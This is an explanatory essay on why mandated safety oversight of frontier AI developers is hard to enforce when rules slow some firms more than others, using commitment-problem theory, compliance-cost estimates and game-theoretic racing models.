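# Enforcing mandated safety oversight of AI developers when it shifts their relative capability

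## What mandated oversight is, and why a shift in relative capability makes it hard to enforce

Mandated oversight of AI developers means safety checks that a government requires by law. It applies mainly to frontier developers, companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic whose AI models are among the most capable yet trained. In *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*, the lawyer Jonathan Tam describes the American federal approach as largely voluntary, with binding duties coming from the states. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026, and laws in New York and Illinois take effect at the start of 2027.

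Safety checks take staff and time, and the burden rarely falls equally on every developer. Enforcement becomes harder when a rule changes relative capability, meaning how far a developer's models are ahead of or behind those of its rivals. A firm that loses ground because of a rule has a reason to fight it, evade it or move somewhere it doesn't apply, even if the firm sincerely agrees that the rule makes everyone safer. The government may also have a reason not to enforce the rule if it wants that firm to beat its rivals.

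### The main forms

The lightest form of oversight is a published safety framework, in which a developer explains how it assesses and limits severe risks. Incident reporting requires the developer to notify the authorities of a serious failure within a deadline, which is 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). In a third-party audit, an outside examiner checks whether the developer is following the law and its own framework. Illinois will require one every year from 2028. In a pre-release review, an evaluator or official examines a model before customers can use it. Several bills in Congress would require this, but none has become law. Limits on training apply earliest, because they restrict what a developer may build. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*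 (November 2026) recommended a power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

These forms of oversight differ in how much they can disrupt competition. A framework or an incident report is mostly paperwork, whereas a review before release can delay a product and a training limit can stop one. The laws in force are among the less disruptive forms. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026), first published by the Carnegie Endowment, describes SB 53 as letting companies design their own risk practices while giving public bodies the power to verify what the companies claim. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends mandated transparency as the right place to start, since the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can. That is a fair argument, and transparency also gives firms less to fight over, but it leaves most decisions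 to the developer. California's November recommendations would raise the competitive stakes by moving many of those decisions to the state, with independent testing at every stage from training to deployment and an emergency power to order a shutdown.

### Equal costs, relative shifts and reversals

Suppose developer A is six months ahead of developer B. A rule that delays both by two months leaves that lead unchanged, though a developer not subject to the rule gains two months on both. If the rule instead delays A by four months and B by one, A's lead shrinks to three months. This is a relative shift, meaning a change in relative capability that occurs because a rule slows some developers more than others. If the rule delays A by eight months and B by one, B ends up a month ahead.

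A rule that binds every competing developer at once can still delay some more than others. One firm may already run the required tests, while another has to build a team to run them. Often the requirements also differ between firms. According to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026), New York's act covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, but only developers with annual revenue above $500 million must register and publish a safety framework. There are good reasons to spare small firms, but the exemption deliberately gives them a slight advantage.

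A shift in relative capability does more harm to a developer when being ahead is more valuable. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, list what the first company to develop a technology can gain: patents or secrets, customers who find it hard to switch, and early access to scarce hardware, data and talent. Where those gains are large, a developer that delays a release for safety may lose far more than the cost of the tests. They also note that late entrants can copy the leader's research and wait until the regulations are clear, and that some studies find late entrants often do better than pioneers. They describe their analysis as one of pessimistic scenarios, in which moving first brings at least a moderate advantage. If that advantage turns out to be weak in AI, much of the difficulty of enforcing mandates goes away.

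### The commitment problem

If a rule makes the whole industry safer, the firms that gain from it could in principle compensate the firms that lose. Everyone would then be better off, but the firms might not reach such a deal.

Political scientists who study war have worked on the same puzzle. Fearon (1995) argued in *Rationalist Explanations for War* that because war is costly, there should nearly always be a settlement that both sides prefer to fighting. He found two convincing reasons why rational states might still fail to reach one. The first is that each side has private information about its own strength and resolve, and an incentive to bluff. The second is a commitment problem, in which a deal would benefit all parties but fails because at least one of them will later be able, and tempted, to break it.

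Preventive war is the standard case. A rising state wants to avoid war while it is still weak, so it promises its declining rival that it will be moderate later. But once it is strong, it can demand more, and the rival will have to accept. The rival foresees this and attacks while its chances are still good. In Fearon's account, the declining state may do this without expecting to be attacked, because it fears the peace it would later have to accept. Both states fully understand each other's motives, and their distrust comes entirely from the position they will be in later.

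Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, showed that the same mechanism operates in this case and several others, including coups, civil wars and politicians' efforts to insulate a policy from their opponents. The parties are dividing a stream of benefits and cannot bind themselves to future divisions. Each can secure a share through some action, such as a war or a coup, that destroys part of the stream. The share each could secure this way changes over time.

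Consider the offer that the rising party can make. It can hand over everything there is to divide today. For the future it can credibly promise only what will be left after it has taken the share it could by then secure by force, since nobody would believe that it will settle for less. If today's payment and the believable part of the promise together come to less than the other party can secure by acting now, no offer will do. In words, Powell's condition is that bargaining fails when power shifts, from one period to the next, by more than the bargaining surplus. The surplus is what there is to divide minus what each side could secure on its own. In symbols:

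δM₁(t+1) − M₁(t) > V − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)]

Here M₁ and M₂ are the amounts that the rising and declining parties, respectively, can secure for themselves, V is the present value of the whole stream, and δ is the value today of one unit received next period. The speed of the shift matters as much as its size, because the same total shift, spread over many periods, may never exceed the surplus in any one of them.

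Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007), in *The Armed Peace*, object that the theory does not specify how fighting resolves the commitment problem that caused the fighting. The objection applies at least partly to lobbying, because a firm that defeats a bill protects its position for that session, but the bill can return in the next one.

### Firms under a government

Fearon uses "anarchy" to mean that no authority can police agreements between states. When two firms are in the same country, however, a court can enforce a contract between them, and a legislature can write a payment into the rule itself and punish a firm that fails to make it. If the law were certain to be enforced, the commitment problem between the firms would largely disappear.

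The problem returns wherever enforcement is doubtful. Verification, which is how an outsider establishes whether a developer is complying with the rule, may miss a breach or find it too late to matter. The time between a breach and its discovery by someone able to respond is called the detection lag. A regulator that knows of a breach may also decide not to enforce the rule even though it has the power to, which is called forbearance.

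The government also has a commitment problem. Powell lists "the inability of one Congress to bind another" among the reasons parties cannot commit to future divisions. A legislature can promise to compensate a firm slowed by oversight, or to subject its rivals to the same checks, but a later legislature or a higher level of government can undo that promise. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a draft federal bill that would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. A developer that had accepted a state's rule because of its terms could lose those terms.

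Developers in different countries have no common government, so Fearon's original argument applies with little change. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies his argument to AI and claims that commitment problems add significantly to the risk of a pre-emptive war before one state develops superintelligent AI.

### Two firms and one rule

In a hypothetical example, firms A and B expect to share future profits of 100 equally, but there is a 20 percent chance of a disaster that destroys everything. Each firm's expected profit is therefore 40, and the total is 80. A proposed rule would cut the chance of disaster to 5 percent, but it would slow B more than A, reducing B's share of the profits to 35 percent.

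| | Chance of disaster | Value to A | Value to B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 20% | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| Rule, no payment | 5% | 61.75 | 33.25 | 95 |
| Rule, and A later pays B 10 from its profits | 5% | 52.25 | 42.75 | 95 |

The two firms together gain 15 from the rule, but B loses 6.75 and will oppose it. A gains 21.75, so it can compensate B and still keep a large gain. If A pays B 10, both firms do better than they would without the rule.

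A would pay B out of future profits, so the payment falls due after the rule has made A the stronger firm. By then B has given up its chance to block the rule and has little left to bargain with, and A would rather keep the 10. B can foresee this, so unless a court or a regulator will make A pay, B should treat the promise as worthless and fight the rule now.

These figures meet Powell's condition if B can block the rule. A can count on 40 before the rule and 61.75 after it, a shift of 21.75, while the surplus from agreement is 15. The shift exceeds the surplus by 6.75, which is the amount B stands to lose.

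A could avoid the problem by paying B a little over 6.75 in cash before the rule takes effect, which would leave B better off. But raising the cash gets harder as the expected shift grows, and B could take the money and keep lobbying. Fearon notes that the rising party could instead give away some of the source of its new strength. He interprets the old diplomatic practice of "compensation" this way, since a state that gained territory was expected to let its rivals gain some too.

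With no payment, B accepts the rule only if its share stays at or above about 42 percent, because 95 percent of 42.1 is 40. In general, the lowest share a firm will accept is its old share, multiplied by the chance of avoiding disaster without the rule and divided by the chance of avoiding it with the rule. Even a rule that removed the danger altogether would only lower B's minimum share to 40 percent. The minimum also depends on what B believes, and a developer that doubts the danger will accept only a small loss of share. If B thinks that the chance of disaster is 4 percent and that the rule would cut it to 1 percent, the same fourfold reduction, it will refuse any share below about 48.5 percent.

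Leaders also have a minimum share of the profits they will accept. On these numbers, if A had started with 60 percent, it would have accepted a fall to about 50.5 percent. It would have given up nearly all of its lead for safety, but it would not have accepted second place.

The example counts only the firms' profits. Askell and colleagues note that safety failures also hurt people who never bought the product, as faulty brakes hurt pedestrians, and that companies tend to spend too little to prevent such harm. Adding the public's losses would make the case for the rule much stronger, but it would not change B's floor.

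### Acceptance and compliance

So far the question has been whether B would accept the rule, meaning support or tolerate it rather than fight it or move out of its reach. Compliance is a separate choice, in which a firm does what a rule in force requires even though it could secretly do otherwise.

Fearon's story of two gunslingers shows that two parties can both want an agreement and still be unable to trust each other to keep it. Each gunslinger would most like to shoot the other in the back at no risk to himself, but prefers living in peace to a gunfight. Both would therefore welcome an agreement to leave each other alone, but without a sheriff neither can be trusted to keep it. Repeated dealings do not help, because the victim of a betrayal is dead and cannot retaliate. Developers seldom face anything so final, but if a developer that falls behind would find it very hard to catch up,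 its threat to retaliate later is weak.

The same thing can happen to the two firms. If a gentler rule leaves B with a 45 percent share, B's prospects are worth 42.75, which is more than 40, so B accepts the rule. But suppose B can secretly skip the slowest checks, which keeps its share at 50 percent and raises the chance of disaster from 5 to 12 percent. B's prospects then rise to 44, so it cheats even though it wanted the rule to pass. The prospects of A, which complied, fall from 52.25 to 44.

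Weak enforcement can even lead a firm to accept a rule. If B plans to comply with the original rule, it ought to object, because compliance would cut it to 35 percent. If it expects to cheat in the same way, with the same result, it would end up at 44 percent and may well support the rule in public. Better inspection would then turn B from a supporter into an opponent. Conversely, a firm may fight a bill to the end and then obey the law, because the penalty for a breach is larger than the gain.

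Askell and colleagues see developers as being in much the same position as the gunslingers. They believe many AI companies would prefer to build systems with risk levels closer to what is best for society, but that competition pushes them to move faster. They argue that companies are more likely to cooperate when they trust each other, when they would all gain a lot from cooperating and all lose a lot if cooperation broke down, when each would lose little by cooperating alone, and when each would gain little by cheating on those who cooperate. Most of these conditions affect both choices. A shift in relative capability undermines cooperation mainly through the last two, because it increases what a company loses by being the honest one.

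Anthropic's draft federal bill, which would override some state laws, is a real case of a developer accepting mandated oversight. According to Baker Botts, it would require outside evaluators to review each covered developer regularly and to report any imminent risk of a listed kind to the Department of Commerce within 72 hours. The bill would bind Anthropic's largest rivals as well as Anthropic, and it would let the government halt a model only through a federal judge and only where the foreseeable harm exceeds $1 billion or 50 people killed or seriously injured. A company can sincerely want such a law and also like those terms, so its support is weak evidence of how it would behave under the law when an honest test result would delay a release.

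Breaches can also be open. In mock compliance, a firm meets the letter of a rule but defeats its purpose, sometimes with the regulator's tolerance. A developer might publish a framework so vague that no conduct could violate it, or hire an auditor who asks only easy questions. A rule like this doesn't slow any firm down, so firms have no reason to oppose it, and a government that dislikes conflict may be content to leave it unchanged.

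## Estimating which developers a rule slows, and by how much

Predicting which developers will fight a rule requires estimating how long it would delay each of them. Weeks are the easiest unit, because an analyst can express most of the burden of oversight as a delay and then roughly convert that delay into capability.

### Where the shift comes from

Some compliance costs are the same for firms of any size. Suppose that writing a safety framework, hiring testers and paying an auditor costs $20 million a year. That is 0.1 percent of revenue for a company with $20 billion in revenue, and 4 percent for one with $500 million. The smaller company will probably hire fewer researchers or buy less computing power as a result. The largest developers are rarely constrained mainly by money. They are short of people who understand a model well enough to test it, and moving those people from the next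 model to compliance work can slow a firm without showing up in its accounts.

Lawmakers often spare small firms with a threshold, such as the $500 million in annual revenue at which New York's publication duties begin. A firm that reaches the threshold takes on the whole cost at once. A developer that earns a 20 percent margin and would pay $10 million a year to comply would need another $50 million of revenue to earn that back, so it is better off at $499 million than anywhere between $500 million and $550 million. A developer that doubles its revenue every year passes through that range in about seven weeks and probably won't bother to stay below the threshold. A threshold based on computing power is easier to stay under, because a developer chooses the size of a training run in advance.

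A review before each release burdens firms that release often the most. The research organisation Epoch AI lists five top-end OpenAI models between December 2025 and July 2026, released four to eleven weeks apart. Whether the delays add up depends on what a developer can do while it waits. With a three-week review, a developer that carries on training its next model releases each model three weeks later than it otherwise would, and the lag doesn't grow. If the review also holds up the next training run, each release adds three weeks to the lag, so the developer is fifteen weeks behind after five releases.

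Oversight can also shift relative capability without delaying anyone. If an auditor leaks a training method that saves a rival two months, the leader's advantage over that rival shrinks as much as if the leader had been delayed two months. The leader usually has the most valuable secrets, so this risk falls mainly on the firm that can most easily bear the other burdens of oversight.

The rule may also not apply to some rivals. A foreign developer may be out of the law's reach, and lawmakers may exempt open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters so that anyone can run or modify them. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* cites a Mozilla estimate from September that the best open-weight models were just over four months behind the leading closed American ones. A four-month delay for every covered firm would nearly close that gap.

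A rule without the exemption could have the opposite effect. Anyone who has a model's parameters can remove its refusals to answer dangerous questions, so a requirement for safeguards that users can't remove would rule out open-weight releases almost entirely.

### From weeks to capability

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from dozens of benchmarks into one score for each model. According to Epoch AI, the highest score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models came out. Epoch AI's *Machine Learning Trends*, a dashboard last updated in December 2025, gave an estimate of 15.5 points a year, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 13 to 18.

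In September 2026 two leading developers stood at 165 and 167. At 15 points a year, that two-point gap equals about seven weeks of progress. Delaying only the leader by seven weeks would therefore erase its lead, and delaying only the follower by the same amount would double the gap. The exact growth rate makes little difference, since the gap is eight weeks at 13 points a year and just under six at 18.

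The scores are much less certain. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, scored 162.5, and Epoch AI gives a 90 percent interval of 159.3 to 165.8. Other top models have similar intervals, of about three points either way. If two scores had independent errors of that size, the interval for a two-point gap would run from about −2.5 to 6.5 points, which means the follower could be anywhere from nine weeks ahead to twenty-three weeks behind. The errors are probably not independent, because Epoch tests the models on overlapping benchmarks, so the real range is likely narrower. Even so, these scores are too imprecise to establish that a seven-week delay would change which firm leads.

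A second index gives further reason to doubt the lead. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models, scored OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 53, tied for first place. But Astra cost $3.26 per task and Fable 5.1 cost $7.63. A customer who cares about price would put Astra clearly ahead, so anyone estimating relative capability should state which kind of lead they are measuring.

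Scores also go out of date quickly. An undated dashboard by Globaia, based on Epoch's data, puts the frontier score at 174. That figure is secondhand, but it shows how much the estimate could change. If one developer reached 174 while its rival stayed at 165, the gap would be nine points, or about seven months, and delaying the leader by seven weeks would close less than a quarter of it. The same dashboard shows twelve changes of leader since March 2023, about one every three or four months. A firm used to the lead changing that often might tolerate losing a few weeks once, but it has more reason to object to losing them on every release.

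In a hypothetical case with three developers, A already runs most of the required tests and loses three weeks. B has to build a testing team and loses ten weeks. The rule does not cover C. The table shows each developer's capability on the same date with and without the rule, assuming each gains 15 points a year.

| Developer | Score without the rule | Delay | Score with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
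| A | 167 | 3 weeks | 166.1 |
| B | 165 | 10 weeks | 162.1 |
| C | 160 | None | 160 |

B falls from two points behind A to four, and its lead over C shrinks from five points to about two. The average delay for the covered firms, six and a half weeks, doesn't show that B loses ground to both A and C and has the strongest reason to fight the rule. A loses a little ground to C but may accept that in exchange for a bigger lead over B.

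### What unequal rules did in other industries

A firm in A's position may want a rule because of what it does to B. Economists call this strategy raising rivals' costs. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in a paper of that name, treated it as a way to exclude competitors. The more familiar way is predatory pricing, in which a firm sells at a loss until its rival gives up, but the rival may doubt that the firm will keep losing money for long enough. Salop and Scheffman (1987) found that raising a rival's costs is more credible than predatory pricing, and that it can work even if the rival stays in business.

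For example, suppose a rule adds $1 to A's cost per unit and $3 to B's, and the market price rises by $2. A then earns $1 more on each unit it sells, so it gains from the rule as long as it doesn't lose too many sales.

Hviid and Olczak note in *Raising rivals fixed costs* that the traditional theory dealt with raising rivals' variable costs, which grow with each unit sold. An early example they give, from Williamson (1968), is negotiating higher wages for key staff. Much of the cost of AI oversight is fixed. A fixed cost gives a rival little reason to charge more, so it helps a leading firm mainly by keeping new firms out or causing weak ones to quit. Delay is more like the variable costs in the original theory, because it hurts a rival that stays in the market.

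In *Predation through Regulation*, Bartel and Thomas (1987) argued that a regulated firm can come out ahead if the rules burden its competitors more, either because compliance costs them more or because inspectors pursue them harder. They looked for this advantage in the effects of US workplace safety and environmental regulation on wages and profits. An AI law with identical duties for everyone could still slow one developer most if the regulator always investigated the best-known company first. Workplace and pollution rules are too different from AI oversight for us to estimate the size of that effect from this study.

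The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, offers more direct evidence, because researchers could watch firms react to it. Websites use outside vendors to place advertisements, host videos and count visitors, and software can detect which vendors a site uses. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, followed more than 27,000 leading websites through 2018, connecting as if from France. A week after enforcement began on 25 May, the average site had dropped about two of its 14.5 vendors, or roughly 15 percent.

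Websites tended to keep the biggest vendors. The study's measure of concentration is the sum of the vendors' squared percentage market shares, which is close to zero for a market of many small firms and 10,000 for a monopoly. It rose from 146 to 171 across all vendors, or 17 percent, and from 348 to 436 in advertising. Sites that had used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor's, then dropped one, kept Google's 98.9 percent of the time. Among vendors other than Google and Facebook, however, concentration fell by 6 percent.

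Johnson and colleagues suggest that websites may favour large vendors because they offer better products or better compliance, which limits the website's own legal risk. AI customers could do the same. A bank might choose the developer with the longest record of clean audits, and a newer developer would lose sales even if the audits had not delayed it. An estimate based only on developers' own costs would leave out those lost sales.

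By the end of 2018, overall concentration had returned to its earlier level, although advertising was still 6.3 percent more concentrated. Concentration may have fallen because websites learned that they could ignore parts of the law, since regulators issued few fines that year and none in this industry until late 2020. But the researchers had no clean comparison group, and websites had been adding vendors for years before the law, so the one-week results are more reliable than the later ones. The study counts business relationships and has no data on prices.

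Under the GDPR, websites with a small share of EU visitors cut more vendors than websites with many EU visitors or none. Johnson and colleagues think this may be because fines can reach 4 percent of a firm's global revenue, which is a large risk for a site that earns little in Europe. An AI law with similar fines could put the most pressure on foreign developers with few local customers, who might find it easier to leave.

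### The charge that leading firms want rules to protect themselves

The GDPR was not intended to help Google and Facebook, but critics of the AI industry suspect that leading developers are calling for safety rules because the rules would hold back cheaper rivals. Max von Thun, director of Open Markets Institute Europe, told Tom's Hardware that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic "don't have huge moats" and warned against letting them "basically form a safety cartel". Kristy Loke, who studies China's approach to AI governance at King's College London, saw "very suspicious timing" in the calls to slow frontier development, which came as Chinese open-weight models were undercutting American prices.

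Of the two critics, Von Thun believes that many of the safety concerns are "very genuinely held", and Loke sees a mixture of safety concerns and commercial anxiety. A firm that fears both an accident and a cheap competitor will support the same bill for both reasons, and may not know which matters more.

Revenue thresholds partly rebut the charge that safety rules are a way for leading firms to hold back their rivals. If a law applies only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, the largest firms bear the compliance costs and start-ups are exempt. But the rivals that most worry the leading firms are well-funded developers that sell cheaply or give their models away, and the threshold exempts them only while their revenue stays below it. The charge is strongest when a rule requires something that open-weight developers cannot provide.

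A regulator could test why a firm supports a testing rule by offering to run the required tests free for any developer without a testing team. Every model would still get the same tests, but firms that already have a team would lose most of the advantage it gives them. A firm that supports the rule for safety should have no objection, so one that withdrew its support probably wanted the advantage.

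### Weak rules on one part of the supply chain

A firm can also have a selfish reason to ask for regulation that harms no one else. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models two companies that build a product together. A developer creates a general-purpose AI model, and a specialist adapts it for a particular use, such as medical screening. A regulator first sets a minimum safety level for one or both companies, which then agree how to split the revenue. Next, the developer invests in safety, and then the specialist decides how much to add.

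In the simplest version, revenue equals the safety level of the finished product. Call that level β₁, and call the level reached by the developer β₀. Each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds, so every further improvement costs more than the one before. If they split the revenue equally, their profits are:

Developer: ½β₁ − β₀²

Specialist: ½β₁ − (β₁ − β₀)²

Without a rule, each company invests until a further improvement would cost more than its share of the extra revenue. The developer stops at 0.25 and the specialist adds another 0.25, so the product reaches 0.5.

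Now suppose the regulator requires the specialist, but not the developer, to reach 0.49. The rule looks harmless, since the product is already safer than that. But the developer can now invest nothing in safety and rely on the law to make the specialist do all the work. The specialist still makes a tiny profit, so it stays in business, but it has no reason to go beyond 0.49. These figures follow from the model's formulas with an equal split:

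| Rule | Safety of the product | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Specialist must reach 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Developer must reach 0.5 and specialist 1 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

The weak rule makes the product slightly less safe and eliminates nearly all of the specialist's profit. The developer, which the rule doesn't bind, gains. Laufer and colleagues prove that in this version, however the companies split the revenue, some weak rule of this kind will backfire, provided each company gets a share. A minimum at or above the level the product would have reached without a rule cannot backfire.

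The stronger rule in the last row doubles safety and leaves both companies better off. They could not reach this outcome by agreement alone, because the specialist moves last. Once the developer had paid to reach 0.5, the specialist would do best to stop at 0.75, leaving the developer a profit of only 0.125. The developer can foresee this, so it would not make the investment. A rule that binds both companies solves this commitment problem. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why some firms openly call for regulation.

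Both effects appeared again across simulations of nearly 50,000 games in which the companies could invest in performance as well as safety. The rules that benefited both companies placed roughly equal demands on each.

The model has only one general developer, so it leaves out the race between frontier developers. It also assumes that nobody cheats and that customers pay more for a safer product. If they did not, a higher safety minimum would probably only add costs. The warning about weak rules is still useful, because lawmakers may be tempted to regulate particular uses of AI rather than the underlying models. An estimate of such a rule's effect should include the companies that build on frontier models, since they may bear the cost while the frontier developer benefits.

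### Signs that an estimate is wrong

If several developers report training runs just below 10²⁶ operations and almost none report runs just above, they are probably changing their plans to avoid being covered by the law. The original estimate will then have included firms that the law doesn't cover. There are few frontier developers, so a cluster may be hard to tell from chance. A regulator could learn more by comparing each firm's earlier plans with the run it carried out. If the rule instead requires a review for each release, the equivalent sign of avoidance would be a developer starting to call its new models minor updates.

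Firms' reactions also help check the estimate. If the firm expected to lose the most time doesn't object, the rule may burden it less than expected, or the firm may not intend to comply. Strong opposition from a firm expected to lose only a few days suggests that the estimate leaves out some other harm, such as the exposure of its secrets. If release dates don't change after a demanding rule takes effect, developers may have prepared early, or the checks may be superficial.

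Timing helps separate a rule's effect from other changes in the industry. In the GDPR study, about three quarters of the first week's fall in vendor use came within two days of the enforcement deadline, which makes other explanations unlikely. A change in capability scores would be much harder to interpret, because an error of three points either way can easily hide a seven-week delay. A regulator could instead require each developer to record how many days its staff and its finished models spend waiting for a check. The regulator could then compare those records with the original estimate.

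## Testing whether a firm would comply, given what its rivals do

An estimate of delay measures what a developer would give up by complying with a rule, but whether it complies also depends on what it expects its rivals to do. The same firm may willingly accept a ten-week delay if the danger is serious and its rivals slow down too, but refuse even a three-week delay if they carry on.

Game theorists test whether firms would comply by looking for an equilibrium, a set of plans in which no firm can do better by changing only its own. If the conduct a rule requires is already an equilibrium, the regulator mainly has to convince each firm that the others will comply. Otherwise, the regulator has to change the firms' incentives with penalties or payments.

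### Two firms and a rising safety threshold

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that can change their speed of development at any time. Speed ranges from zero (a pause) to one (the fastest possible). A firm's capability is the total of its past progress, so a pause leaves it unchanged.

A safety threshold represents the state of safety research and how well institutions have prepared. It rises at a constant rate g, between zero and one. If g is one half, a firm at full speed advances twice as fast as the threshold.

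The risk depends only on the more capable firm. There is no danger while its capability is at or below the threshold. Above the threshold, a disaster can strike at any moment and would permanently end both firms' profits. As capability gets further ahead of safety, the hazard (the rate at which disaster strikes) may rise but never falls.

Until a disaster happens, a firm with capability A₁ and a rival at A₂ earns profits at the rate

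exp(αA₁ − βA₂)

α measures how strongly a firm's own progress raises its profit, and β measures how strongly its rival's progress lowers that profit. Because α is larger than β, both firms earn more when both advance equally. Each firm maximizes its total future profits, discounted at a rate r and adjusted for the chance of disaster. Firms ignore harm to anyone else, and Fudenberg and Koh note that cooperation would be easier if firms took that harm into account.

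When both firms race, they run at full speed forever and pull steadily away from the threshold. When both pace, they stay on the threshold and rise with it at speed g, at no risk. If one firm starts ahead, pacing means the leader slows down while the other firm races until it catches up.

### The effective hazard and the two cutoffs

Since the hazard may grow during a race, Fudenberg and Koh reduce it to a single figure. The effective hazard is the constant hazard that would make a race starting at the threshold worth as much to a firm as the race it actually faces. If R is the value of that race per unit of current profit, then

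effective hazard = 1/R − (r − α + β)

Two cutoffs determine which outcomes are possible:

Lower cutoff: (1 − g)(α − β)

Upper cutoff: (1 − g)α

Each cutoff is the growth in profit that a firm gives up by slowing from full speed to g. If both firms slow down, each loses some of its own progress but is hurt less by its rival's, so each gives up (1 − g)(α − β). A firm that slows down alone gives up (1 − g)α.

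With α = 2, β = 1 and g = ½, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.0. If the effective hazard is below 0.5, racing is an equilibrium but permanent pacing from a level start is not. A firm that races from a level start gets at least the value of a joint race whatever its rival does, and when the hazard is this low, a joint race is worth more than pacing. Between 0.5 and 1.0, racing and pacing are both equilibria, though both firms would prefer to pace. Above 1.0, pacing is still an equilibrium but racing is not, because a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does.

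The distance between the cutoffs is (1 − g)β, so the middle range is wide when a rival's progress greatly harms a firm. In a hypothetical market where α is 1 and β is 0.95 per year, a firm racing against a stationary rival would multiply its profit by 2.7 in a year, but if both raced, each would gain only about 5 percent. If g is still one half, the cutoffs are hazards of 0.025 and 0.5 a year, or annual chances of disaster of roughly 2.5 and 39 percent. Nobody has measured α and β for frontier AI. But if developers mostly take customers from one another, many of the risk levels that people seriously debate would fall in the middle range, where a firm's choice depends on its rival's.

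Faster progress in safety makes pacing easier to sustain. If the hazard is constant above the threshold, raising g from 0.5 to 0.9 in the first example lowers the cutoffs to 0.1 and 0.2. Public money for safety research could therefore replace some enforcement, but not all of it. Fudenberg and Koh find that when the hazard grows in proportion to the gap, a low enough risk still sustains racing as g approaches one.

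### What a leader gains by slowing down

Fudenberg and Koh illustrate the middle range with an effective hazard of 0.9 and a discount rate of 3. One firm starts on the safety threshold, 0.1 ahead of its rival. If it slows to the threshold's speed while the rival races, the rival catches up in 0.2 units of time. The leader's profit stays flat until then, because the effects of its own progress and its rival's cancel out. After discounting, the profit it earns in that time is worth 0.150 per unit of starting profit.

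Whether the leader slows down depends on what the rival does after catching up. If the rival keeps racing, the leader has to race too, and the rest of its future is worth 0.189. Its total payoff from slowing down is then 0.3396, slightly less than the 0.3448 it would have earned by racing from the start, so it doesn't slow down. If the rival instead begins to pace once it has caught up, the rest of the leader's future is worth 0.220 and the total rises to 0.370, so the leader would slow down.

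The table adds results for the follower and for a rule that holds both firms at the safe speed from the beginning. The added figures come from the same formulas, and each firm's value is per unit of its own starting profit.

| What the firms do | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|
| Both race from the start | 0.345 | 0.345 |
| Leader slows until the follower catches up, then both race | 0.340 | 0.428 |
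| Leader slows until the follower catches up, then both pace | 0.370 | 0.469 |
| A rule holds both at the safe speed from the start | 0.400 | 0.400 |

Without a rule, the leader has to give up its lead to gain safety. A larger lead means a longer wait, and with these numbers a leader more than about 0.29 ahead would rather race forever than start waiting at once. A rule that preserves the gap gives the leader 0.4 however large its lead is. The follower does better under a rule that lets it catch up, and it can fairly argue for one, since it is below the threshold and slowing it adds no safety. But both firms prefer either form of pacing to a race, so they could agree on how much of the lead to preserve.

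The numbers are only illustrative. A discount rate of 3 is far too high for a year, so if investors discount at 10 percent a year, one unit of time in the example lasts 30 years. Fudenberg and Koh also require the discount rate to exceed α − β, so profits in a joint race must grow more slowly than investors discount them. AI revenue is now growing much faster than investors' discount rate, although it can't do so forever.

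### How soon a rival must notice

In the model so far, each firm sees the other's progress immediately. In practice, a developer may use a model internally for months before releasing it. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a fixed lag between developing a capability and deploying it, and a rival learns of the progress only at deployment.

A firm that secretly races gains a lead of (1 − g)L, where L is the lag before anyone can respond. If g is one half, four hidden months at full speed put it two months ahead, measured in full-speed progress. The rival then races too, but never closes the gap. The fear of starting a race deters firms from cheating, but that fear weakens as the prize for cheating grows.

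In the middle range, pacing can therefore be sustained only if the lag is below a certain limit. Fudenberg and Koh prove this for cases in which the hazard never rises above the upper cutoff. If the effective hazard is below the lower cutoff, pacing can't be sustained at any lag. If it is at or above the upper cutoff, firms will pace regardless of the lag, because each would do so even if its rival never found out.

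Their formula gives the time within which hidden progress must come to light in the hypothetical market above, assuming a discount rate of 10 percent a year and a constant hazard beyond the threshold. The limit is about seven weeks at a hazard of 3 percent a year, seven and a half months at 5 percent, and nineteen months at 10 percent. An annual audit of the kind Illinois will require could leave a breach hidden for up to a year, which is within the limit only in the 10 percent case. The exact figures are less reliable than the general pattern that inspectors must be faster when firms see less danger. Fudenberg and Koh suggest placing an outside evaluator, such as METR, which tests frontier models, inside each company.

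Faster detection can also backfire. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), which presents an earlier model, assumes that a firm that stops can never restart. If news of a stop travels too slowly, two firms may race until disaster is certain. If it travels quickly, each firm prefers to stop second, after confirming that its rival has stopped. Each firm also suspects that its rival may be a type that never stops. With little trust, every equilibrium is a race to disaster. With moderate trust, faster detection can at first destroy an equilibrium in which both firms stop immediately, because a firm then loses little by waiting for confirmation. Once detection is fast enough, that equilibrium returns. A law can avoid much of this problem by setting one start date for everyone.

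### Models that reach other conclusions

Earlier models of AI races left out most of these responses. In *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016), each developer chooses only once how much safety to sacrifice for speed, so none can react to what a rival does. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models repeated rounds in which an unsafe developer moves s times as fast as a safe one. If s is 1.5, the unsafe developer finishes in 20 rounds a race that takes a safe one 30. Only the risk-takers lose their gains in a disaster in this model, whereas in Fudenberg and Koh's a disaster ruins the careful firm too.

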